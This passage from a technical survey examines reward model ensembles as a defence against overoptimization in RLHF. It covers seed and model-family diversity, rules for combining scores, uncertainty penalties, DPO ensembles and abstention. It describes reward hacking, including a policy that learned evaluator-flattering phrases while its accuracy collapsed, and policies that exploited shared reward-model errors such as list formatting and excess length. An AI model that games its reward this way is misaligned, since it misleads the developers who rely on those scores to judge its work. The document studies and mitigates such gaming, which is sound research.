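Eisenstein and colleagues examined the conjecture the following year. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles using only claims the article supports. They trained the reward models on human comparisons for the first two tasks and, for the third, on labelled examples of whether one text follows from another.

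The 25 models had similar accuracy on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which response was best. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57 per cent of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40 per cent if they did not. Reinforcement learning against one of the models reduced their agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

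Selection also inflated the scores. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, the winner scored 2.88 on average according to that model, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 according to models from other runs. Rescoring with models from the same run therefore exposed about half of the inflation that rescoring with models from other runs did.

They next built ensembles of five members that differed in either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human data, judged the results. The table shows win rates against the starting policy for best-of-n with the largest reward models, and the judge's average score after reinforcement learning with the smallest ones. The ensembles in the table average their members' scores.

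| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 | Dialogue after RL, λ = 0.05 | Dialogue after RL, λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the KL penalty lowered the score in every row, which is overoptimization. The fine-tuning ensemble's score fell about as much as the single model's, while the pretraining ensemble's fell much less. But with the largest reward models and the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same on summaries after reinforcement learning, about 2.36 each, compared with 1.73 for single models. On the news task, neither ensemble did much better than a single model.

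A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models may share their mistakes, so Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the responses using PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons. Its judgments also favoured the ensembles over single models, though in best-of-n the advantage of pretraining ensembles was significant on summaries but not on dialogue. They also showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's did.

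Some exploits persisted with every ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the answers were lists when the reward came from any of three of the five members of a pretraining ensemble, or from the whole ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, although human judges had only slightly favoured such summaries. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague statement is harder to contradict.

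Eisenstein and colleagues argue that optimization moves the policy far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The habit of writing lists is a worrying case because several members favoured lists even though there was no obvious reason in the labels to prefer them.

These models are tiny by present standards. Few developers could afford to pretrain a current large model five times just to vary the seed, although Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained networks for others to use.

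### Do larger networks disagree less?

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives a reason to expect that the problem grows with size. Suppose a developer trains many networks, sorts them into groups of M, and treats each group's average prediction as one member. The variance between these averages falls in proportion to 1/M. With large enough groups, the members all agree, even on inputs that the data contain no information about. Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like such a group because it averages over many internal units. Several wide networks would then agree because of their width, whether or not the data support their predictions.

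Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, their accuracy stayed about the same but their disagreement shrank, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothes. Kirsch also split one wide network into ten overlapping parts, chosen to be as different as possible while still recognizing digits, and recovered most of the disagreement of a normal ensemble. These results fit the hypothesis but do not prove it.

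The spread can shrink and still rank inputs usefully. In the same experiment, disagreement separated clothes from digits slightly better in wider networks. A developer who moves to a larger network will probably still need to readjust any penalty or threshold that depends on the size of the spread.

Eisenstein and colleagues' figures for reward models show no such collapse, which would have made agreement rise with model size. When two models from the same pretraining run each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed 59 per cent of the time at 220 million parameters, 55 per cent at 770 million and 43 per cent at 3 billion. Models from different runs agreed 30, 26 and 26 per cent of the time at those sizes. Current models are far larger than 3 billion parameters, so a similar comparison at their scale would be valuable.

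### Members from different model families

A developer who cannot afford several pretraining runs can use models that different companies have already pretrained. The members then differ in architecture, training data and method as well as in seed. They cannot share a network, so the developer still has to pay to run each one.

Models from different families can still make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were prompted to act as judges and had not been fine-tuned on preferences. In the main test, each model decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An error was a judgement that differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation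 between two judges' errors was 0.39, from which Kohli calculated that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

Some correlation is natural because some items are hard or ambiguous for everyone. But most of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges remained after Kohli adjusted for item difficulty. The result also held on RewardBench, which tests judges on response pairs with a known better answer, a task closer to what reward models do. There the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones, and their majority vote was right 92.7 per cent of the time, against 95.5 per cent for the best single judge.

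Choosing judges from different families made surprisingly little difference. The error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the highest correlation was between Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, found a wider gap, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of its configurations seem to differ only in the prompt, which would explain the higher correlation within families. Its 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel outperformed each of its members.

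These studies measure errors on fixed items, whereas training a policy favors outputs that exploit errors. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics by asking evaluators whether its answers were correct and rewarding it for the probability they gave to "Yes". With a single evaluator, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept increasing. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families, including the model being trained. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way.

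The new tricks worked on most of the evaluators but not necessarily all of them, so a more cautious rule than averaging might have delayed the collapse. Outside information did help, and giving the evaluator the correct answers for just 1 per cent of the training prompts prevented most of the collapse. Using models from different families adds variety with less compute than pretraining new ones, but these models were trained on much of the same text, and a policy can find the weaknesses they share.

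### How many members?

Ensembles usually have five members, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that. Ahmed and colleagues used three because, they say, Coste and colleagues found no gain from a fourth or fifth. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided 90 per cent of the independent information that nine did. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent ones.

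*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that optimizing the average of several reward models gets closer to optimizing the ideal reward as more models are added. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so four times as many models would halve it. This requires the models' errors to cancel out on average. An error they all share stays in the average at full size, however many models there are.

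Estimating the spread of the scores takes more members than estimating their average. If the members are independent results of the same training procedure, the chance that one more would score a given response outside the range of the first k is 2/(k + 1), because each of the k + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. With five members, this chance is one in three. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from five members is typically off by about a third, and one estimated from 42 members by about a ninth. Better estimates of the spread may account for some of the improvement that Gleave and Irving saw in larger ensembles.

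Ensemble members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed show only the variation caused by the seed. A developer with the budget for more members will therefore probably gain more from fine-tuning another pretrained network than from another fine-tuning run on the same one.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Because Bradley–Terry training leaves the constant C(x) free for each prompt, different members will generally end up with different constants.

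Suppose that three members score two responses, P and Q, as (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two of them score P higher, and the median score is 1 for P and 0 for Q. Adding 10 to both of the first member's scores and subtracting 10 from both of the second's gives (11, 10), (−9, −10) and (0, 1). Each member still ranks the responses the same way and fits the data equally well, but the median is now 0 for P and 1 for Q, so the ensemble selects Q even though two of its three members score it lower.

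When the constants are far apart, the median is the score of whichever member has the middle constant, and the minimum is the score of whichever has the lowest. The ensemble then amounts to a single reward model, and which one it is varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. The average can still be used to choose between responses, because it favours P by a third of a point whatever the constants are. But the constants inflate the spread. In the example, they raise the standard deviation of P's scores from about 0.5 to about 8, which would look like great uncertainty.

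Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair, y⁻ for the rejected one, and J(r) for the usual Bradley–Terry objective. They then fit r by maximizing

J(r) − η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

with η = 0.01. (Their paper prints a plus sign before η, but a penalty has to be subtracted when the objective is maximized.) The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum, so for a single pair they do not conflict. A reward model that puts the preferred response three points ahead will score the two at 1.5 and −1.5. If the data contain several pairs for a prompt, the best constant makes the average score over those pairs zero. A score of 1 then means one point better than the typical training response to that prompt, and it means this for every member.

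The method is limited because members trained on different bootstrap samples have their zero set by different responses. Nothing forces the scores on a new prompt to centre on zero either, so the developer can only hope that the centring carries over from training. Reward models trained on labels for individual responses, as in the news task, have no free constant and need no such correction.

With models that someone else has already trained, the developer can standardize the scores instead. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract a member-specific constant μⱼ from member j's score and divide by a member-specific scale τⱼ:

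standardized score = (sⱼ(x, y) − μⱼ)/τⱼ.

In the simplest case, μⱼ and τⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of member j's scores on held-out data. This puts models with quite different raw score ranges on a similar scale, but μⱼ is the same for every prompt, while the unwanted constant varies by prompt. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected variance between members is the sum of one part from the constants that remain for the prompt and another from errors specific to each response. If three members have remaining constants of 1, 0 and −1 on some prompt, the first part adds two thirds of a squared point to the expected variance for its responses. A system that abstains when the variance is high might then refuse to answer unnecessarily.

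A more thorough correction is to have each member score a few reference responses to the same prompt and subtract their average from its other scores. The constant then cancels exactly, on new prompts as well as old ones. Zhang and colleagues' use of reference responses, which greatly improved their results on summaries, has this effect. The correction requires extra responses for every prompt, and with only a few of them the average is noisy.

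Dividing by τⱼ is a separate decision from centring. In a Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the probability that one response is preferred, and after rescaling it no longer gives that probability. A reward model that has learned very little may also give all responses nearly the same score, and dividing by its small standard deviation amplifies its noise to the same scale as the other members' scores. For members trained with the same objective on the same comparisons, it is therefore better to centre the scores for each prompt without rescaling them. Members from different families usually do need rescaling. Afrin and Shihab point out that converting their scores to ranks is not enough, because the difference in quality between adjacent ranks can vary. They suggest fitting each member's scores to a common target on held-out data, which requires collecting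 some trusted judgements of quality first.

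## Penalizing disagreement during training

To train a policy against an ensemble, a developer has to combine the members' scores into one number per response. The obvious method is to average them, while more conservative methods give less reward to responses that only some members score highly. The combined score then replaces the single reward model's score in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

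### Four ways to combine the scores

Write m for the average of the members' scores for a response and s for their standard deviation. The four usual rules are

average: m

average minus standard deviation: m − c·s

average minus variance: m − λ·s²

minimum: minᵢ rᵢ(x, y).

The developer chooses c or λ. Since λ now weights the spread, κ denotes the weight of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues, who introduced ensembles to the study of overoptimization in language models, call the first rule mean optimization, the third uncertainty-weighted optimization, and the last worst-case optimization.

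For the three answers scored earlier by five members, the rules give these values, with c = 1 and λ = 0.5:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.998 | 0.68 | 1.798 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | −1 | 1.7 |

B's scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1 have a variance of 1.44, and A's have a variance of 0.004. The variance penalty lowers B's score from 1.4 to 0.68 but hardly changes A's, so A overtakes B. This happens for any λ above 0.28. C, which all five members overrate, stays on top under every rule because its scores barely differ and so incur almost no penalty.

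The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, while the standard deviation penalty does not. If every score doubles, the average and the standard deviation both double, so the ranking of responses under the standard deviation penalty stays the same. The variance quadruples, which affects the ranking under the variance penalty in the same way as doubling λ. A value of λ chosen for the variance penalty therefore applies only to a particular scale of scores.

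When c is small, m − c·s is exactly the lower expected reward of a credal set. It is the smallest weighted average of the k members' rewards over all weightings within a fixed distance of equal weights, where c is √k times that distance. These weightings are all nonnegative, and so form a credal set, as long as c is at most 1/√(k − 1), which is 0.5 for five members. With c = 0.5, the worst weighting for B gives r₅ a weight of 0.4 and each other member 0.15, for a value of 0.8. With a larger c, some of the weightings include negative weights, which are not probabilities.

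More strangely, the variance penalty can lower a response's reward when one member's score rises. Raising a member's score increases m − λs² only while that score is less than 1/(2λ) above the average, which is one point when λ = 0.5. Suppose that all five members score one response at 1, and that four of them score another at 1 while the fifth scores it at 6. No weighting of the members makes the first response better. But the second has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so its penalized reward is 0, against 1 for the first. The theory of credal sets does not support this result, though a developer might defend it on the grounds that a score of 6 probably comes from a faulty member.

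### An adversary who pays to reweight the members

Hahami and colleagues derive three of the four rules from a single formula. Suppose an adversary chooses weights q₁, …, qₖ for the members so as to make a response look as bad as possible, but has to pay for departing from equal weights. The price is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen weights and equal ones. The response is then worth

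min over q of: Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(k·qᵢ).

Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the weights adding up to one, gives qᵢ proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β). Low-scoring members thus get more weight. It follows that log(k·qᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the plain average over the members. Substituting this into the cost cancels the term Σ qᵢrᵢ, and what remains is

value = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

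When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary's weights nearly equal, so the value is close to the average. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring member, and the value approaches the minimum. For any positive β, the value is at most β log k above the minimum. The credal set still contains every weighting, as it does for maximin, but weightings further from equal incur a larger penalty.

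The variance penalty appears when one expands the formula in powers of 1/β:

value = m − s²/(2β) + μ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ₃ is the average cubed deviation from m. If the scores are normally distributed, all the terms after the second vanish, so the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) is exact. Otherwise it is an approximation, and for B it is a poor one:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact value of B | Variance penalty |
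|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.68 | −2.2 |
| 0.05 | 10 | −0.92 | −13.0 |

At β = 1 the approximation penalizes B too little. B's spread comes from a single very low score, which makes μ₃ strongly negative, and the approximation omits μ₃. At β = 0.2 it penalizes B far too much, giving it a reward of −2.2 even though B's lowest score from any member is −1 and no weighting of the members can produce a lower reward. For A, whose scores are close together, the two columns would agree to within 0.01 throughout.

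Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because these give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. This is a good reason if the members are a sample from a larger population of reward models and the developer wants the value for that population. But if the members are the credal set, there is nothing to estimate. The exact formula takes no more computation, and its result cannot fall below the lowest score.

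The same paper also shows that uncertainty alone does not justify caution. In a standard Bayesian account of reinforcement learning that treats the reward as a random quantity, the signs change and the value becomes +β log E[exp(r/β)]. Spread then raises the effective reward, and B's value is 1.79 at β = 1. The justification for a penalty must instead be that optimization selects for responses whose scores are too high.

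### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues tested the average, the variance penalty and the minimum using the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The comparisons covered 46,000 instructions. To imitate disagreement among human annotators, they made a second version of the dataset with 25 per cent of the labels reversed. Each ensemble had five members trained on all the data, differing only in their random seed.

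The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of GPU time. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules raised the final gold score over the average result for a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty (λ = 0.5) showed no overoptimization, while the average overoptimized on the noisy labels.

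The percentages have limited meaning because they depend on where zero lies, and a reward score has no natural zero. With clean labels, the plain average of the five reward models did about as well as the cautious rules, so most of the benefit there came from using five models instead of one. Caution mattered mainly when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty gave better final policies than the average or a single reward model, but the gold score still fell from its peak. Adding a KL penalty with κ = 0.01 prevented this drop without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed κ = 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse.

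Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed as the policy trained. With noisy labels, the variance between their rewards grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the average reward, but only about 20 per cent with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the average drifts towards responses that one or two members greatly overrate.

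The gains held for larger reward models, including one about as large as the policy, and for different amounts of data. But the experiment favoured ensembles because the reversed labels were random. Unlike labels from biased annotators, they did not push all five members towards a shared error of the kind Eisenstein and colleagues found soon afterwards.

### Choosing λ alongside the KL penalty

Choosing λ requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, because a larger λ always lowers the penalized reward. Coste and colleagues used the gold score and found that a wide range of λ values worked about equally well.

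With real users, the developer needs fresh human comparisons of the outputs at several values of λ. Producing those outputs takes fairly little compute with best-of-n, because the developer can reuse one set of scored responses for every λ, whereas reinforcement learning requires a new training run for each. But the best λ for one method may not suit the other, because a trained policy can produce responses that the starting policy almost never would.

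Hahami and colleagues propose a default that needs no tuning: set the adversary's penalty coefficient β equal to the KL penalty's weight κ, so that λ = 1/(2κ). At κ = 0.01, the weight that worked for Coste and colleagues, this gives λ = 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 used in the run described above. B's reward would be about −71. They point out that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal, and they suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for badly calibrated spread. Their default is best treated as a theoretical reference point, because it becomes extreme when the KL penalty is weak, which is when developers most want an ensemble to help.

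Five members also give only a rough estimate of the variance, so two responses that deserve the same penalty can easily receive very different ones. Coste and colleagues compute the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by k, while Hahami and colleagues divide it by k − 1. Dividing by k − 1 raises B's variance from 1.44 to 1.8 and lowers its penalized reward at λ = 0.5 from 0.68 to 0.50. Anyone who reuses a published λ should therefore use the same divisor and score scale.

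The spread penalty and the KL penalty do not do the same job. With both in place, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp((m − λs²)/κ).

Suppose that A, B and C are equally likely under π₀ and that κ = 0.1. Without a spread penalty, training makes B 55 times as likely as A, while with λ = 0.5 it makes A 24 times as likely as B. C becomes about 3,000 times as likely as A whatever the value of λ, because A and C have the same variance. Raising κ to 1 reduces this ratio to 2.2. The KL penalty restrains every large departure from the starting policy, including departures towards shared errors, but it also holds back real improvements. The spread penalty can avoid holding back those improvements if the members agree on them. It is therefore more sensible to use both penalties in moderation than to rely heavily on one.

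It is also possible to build the spread into the KL penalty. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, multiply the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) by the variance of the response's score before averaging it, so that the policy can move freely towards responses on which the members agree but pays heavily to move towards the others. They state that the best policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the estimated reward, σ² its variance and β the weight of the constraint. This cannot be quite right, since adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt would change the policy. Solving the problem directly gives

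π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((R − ν)/(βσ²) − 1),

where ν is a number for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Any constant added to the rewards goes into ν and cancels.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by having it continue the openings of film reviews. Ten heads on a shared network provided the rewards. The researchers trained 40 policies with the variance-weighted penalty and compared them with ordinarily trained policies, adjusting the penalties so that both groups moved equally far from GPT-2. A larger reward model scored the results. GPT-2 averaged 0.19, the variance-penalized policies 0.22 with a variance of 0.012, and the ordinary policies 0.34 with a variance of 0.06.

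Banerjee and Gopalan conclude that the cautious policies are safer, and they prove for a simplified version of the method that caution makes a policy less likely to end up worse than the starting point. But if the policies' scores are roughly normal, their own figures imply that about 39 per cent of the cautious policies fall below GPT-2's average, against about 27 per cent of the ordinary ones. The cautious policies vary less, but they improve so little that even a small shortfall puts them below the baseline.

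### Mixing the average case with the worst

A developer can also limit caution by giving the worst case only part of the weight. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, train the policy to maximize

w · V₀(π) + (1 − w) · minᵢ Vᵢ(π),

where V₀ is the expected reward under one trusted reward function and the Vᵢ are the expected rewards under the members. This is the lower expected reward for a credal set in which every distribution gives the trusted function a weight of at least w. The formula takes the minimum for the whole policy, although their discussion of the training runs treats it as the lowest score for each response.

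Their ensemble had five heads on a shared network with 8 billion parameters. Each head gave a mean and a standard deviation for the reward, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplied the trusted score for that response. They trained policies with w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and tested them on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. After 800 steps, accuracy was higher than with the trusted score alone by 2.42 percentage points at w = 0.4 and by 2.03 points at w = 0.6. After 200 steps, the gains were only 0.99 and 1.40 points, so caution helped more as optimization went on. However, these benchmarks measure only whether the model keeps its abilities, not whether people like its answers.

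Yan and colleagues also tested the extreme case in which the reward models have learned nothing, by giving each head random scores and training for 200 steps. The policy deteriorated less when it trained on the lowest of the five scores than on a single random score, and least when every response got the same reward. Their explanation is that taking the minimum narrows the range of the rewards, so the rewards change the policy less. But averaging narrows the range even more. For five independent normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67 and the average has one of 0.45. If noise were the only problem, the average would be the better choice. The minimum is useful when only some members penalize a defect.

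### Estimating uncertainty without an ensemble

There are cheaper ways to get a penalty than keeping several large reward models in memory. Zhang and colleagues need only one reward model, whose final-layer weights they vary. If e(x, y) stands for the features that this layer weighs up, their estimate of the score's uncertainty is

U(x, y) = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = ρI + Σ eeᵀ.

The sum runs over the responses in the training data, I is the identity matrix, ρ is a small positive number, and b sets the degree of confidence.

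Suppose, for example, that there are two features, ρ = 1, and the data consist of 99 responses with features (1, 0). Then M is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. Another response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b, ten times as much. Calculating the uncertainty takes little extra compute during scoring, since the developer can compute M⁻¹ once in advance.

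The formula relies on an idealized theory of infinitely wide networks. It also counts responses one at a time, although comparisons only give information about differences between responses. A feature that both responses in every pair share would therefore look well understood, even though the data contain no information about its value.

Even so, U did well in practice. In a gold-model experiment with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. The spread of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, an ensemble of similar total size, followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries. GPT-4 and human annotators then compared policies trained with the two penalties. The policy trained with U won by 39.5 per cent to 31.0 on dialogues and by 64.0 to 26.0 on summaries. These results suggest that, for a similar total number of parameters,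 one larger reward model may work better than three smaller ones. They do not show that U measures uncertainty better than an ensemble does, because the larger model probably also gave more accurate scores.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unfamiliar responses in best-of-n sampling. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy, so it should do badly on unusual ones. They then subtract λ times its squared error from the reward. This reverses a reinforcement learning method that gives a program a bonus for finding situations it predicts badly.

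They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter policy and up to 512 responses per question. The predictor had seen only questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two tests were MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has varied reasoning puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
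|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the overoptimization on GSM8K and some of it elsewhere. Surprisingly, ignoring the reward and picking the most predictable response (last row) did better than either alternative on both unfamiliar tests. This may be because correct answers to reasoning problems look more typical than wrong ones. The most typical response is unlikely to be the best when the task is to write a poem or give advice.

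### Good responses that look unfamiliar

The main objection to penalizing spread is that some of the unfamiliar responses on which members disagree are excellent, so a policy that avoids disagreement may never learn to give a better answer than any the annotators saw. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original policy, since these methods discourage good and bad novel responses alike. Their own penalty is open to a milder version of this criticism, because it also depends on how unusual a response is, regardless of why.

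A penalty for disagreement can be right on average even if unfamiliar responses are as good as familiar ones. Suppose that the true values of responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar responses and 1 for unfamiliar ones. A familiar response that scores 1.5 has an expected true value of 1.49. An unfamiliar one that scores 2 has an expected true value of only 1, because error contributes more to high scores among unfamiliar responses. The familiar response is therefore the better choice even without risk aversion. But an unfamiliar response that scores 4 has an expected value of 2 and should be preferred to both. The right correction here grows with the score and is zero for an unfamiliar response with an average score, whereas a fixed penalty for variance lowers that response's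 score too.

Yan and colleagues offer a second answer, which is that most prompts have many good responses. A policy that misses one can find another, but a policy rewarded for a bad response may keep moving in the wrong direction. They report that training on the lowest of the members' scores beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks, though hardly anyone would propose training on the highest. Their comparison with the average is more informative. Training on the average gave results between the other two, and policies trained on it also tended to decline late in training. The argument is plausible for ordinary requests, where a decent answer is easy to find, and weaker for problems with only one good solution, which may be new.

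The most constructive way to handle unfamiliar responses is to find out whether they are good. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trains two language models, the Leader and the Follower, to search for comparisons that people should label. The Leader answers a prompt. The Follower sees the answer and writes an alternative that makes the ensemble disagree as much as possible about which is better. The Leader learns to give answers that make this difficult. Both models are also trained with a KL penalty.

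The ensemble had five preference models trained on separate sets of prompts, and a language model oracle defined the correct preferences. On new comparisons, the ensemble agreed with the oracle 92.0 per cent of the time in the tenth of cases with the least variance and 59.4 per cent in the tenth with the most. Variance is a moderately good guide to errors, since a randomly chosen error had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67 per cent of the time. Some of this relationship may be due to comparisons that are nearly tied, where predicted probabilities vary more and mistakes are common anyway.

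Of the comparisons that the trained pair generated, 9.6 per cent were errors that passed a threshold for high disagreement, against 4.4 per cent for the untrained pair. The untrained pair produced more errors in total (34.3 per cent against 19.4), but a smaller share of them passed the threshold. Training therefore helps the search find errors that an ensemble can detect, but not errors that its members share. Formenti and colleagues have not yet shown that labelling these comparisons and retraining makes the ensemble harder to exploit.

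The Leader was trained only to give answers that left little room for disagreement, not to be preferred. The oracle still preferred its answers 54.9 per cent of the time to those of a policy trained by an established method for maximizing preference, and 50.7 per cent of the time to those of another. In these small experiments, avoiding disagreement did not make the answers noticeably worse.

### Ensembles for direct preference optimization

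Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives the reward implied by any policy, r(x, y) = κ · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO has no explicit scores to penalize, but several DPO policies still form an ensemble of implicit reward models.

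*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* uses this idea in a method called PEPO, which splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one adapter on each. Taking the lowest implicit reward amounts to taking the lowest probability, so the combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any ensemble member gives it, after a correction for the constants.

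Suppose, leaving out that correction, that one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The smallest probability for each response is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, and rescaling gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The second response is now the most likely, although neither member gave it the highest probability. To sample from this policy, one draws a response from either member and accepts it with a probability equal to the smallest value for that response divided by the value from the member that produced it. This takes 2.5 attempts on average here, and more when the members' probabilities overlap less. A faster version, used in most of the experiments, combines the members' probabilities for each successive piece of text instead of the whole response.

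Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO levelled off. PEPO's best policies beat the starting model 76.1 per cent of the time for Llama (8 billion parameters) and 87.2 per cent for Mistral (7 billion). The better of two earlier cautious versions of DPO reached 70.7 and 82.8 per cent.

The paper also proves that PEPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other responses poorly. The proof applies only to a finite list of prompts and responses, with a separate probability for each, and it requires an ensemble that grows with the logarithm of their number. With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 possible responses and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the ensemble needs more than 80 members. The experiments used two or three, and adding more eventually hurt performance because each member then had less data.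 The proof therefore gives a reason to think that the approach is sound, but it does not explain these results.

### Whether offline caution can backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can make later exploitation worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three strengths of the term that keeps it close to its starting point. They then trained each version further against the average of three reward models, while measuring its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which reward exceeded accuracy, each taken relative to its starting value. It came to 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

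Three values in increasing order are weak evidence, because they would come out in this order one time in six if caution had no effect. The reported significance level below 0.05 therefore cannot be right. The strength of the KL penalty in the second stage also depended on the strength of caution in the first, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline training.

The measure of the gap between reward and accuracy is unstable. Reward trailed accuracy for most of training, and in the least cautious version the gap reached about −3 million. This is likely because the measure divides by the starting accuracy, which may have been zero in the first batch. The damage score ignores all negative values.

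The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that caution makes the policy's responses less varied, leaving the policy fewer honest ways to improve. But entropy, a measure of variety, was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. They also state that entropy falls as caution increases, while the derivation in their appendix shows that it rises.

The experiment provides little evidence about spread penalties, because the second stage maximized the ensemble's average without penalizing disagreement. The members' standard deviation was somewhat higher for the more cautious versions (2.09 against 1.80), which is a reason to check whether a policy that starts close to its original behaviour stays where the reward models agree. A fair test would keep the second-stage KL penalty fixed, repeat each setting with several random seeds, and run the second stage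 with and without a spread penalty.

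## Abstaining or deferring when the members disagree

A spread penalty changes which response a system gives, but the system still has to give one. A system that can abstain may instead reject every candidate and use a fixed fallback, such as a refusal. The system defers when its fallback is to pass the decision to a person or a stronger judge.

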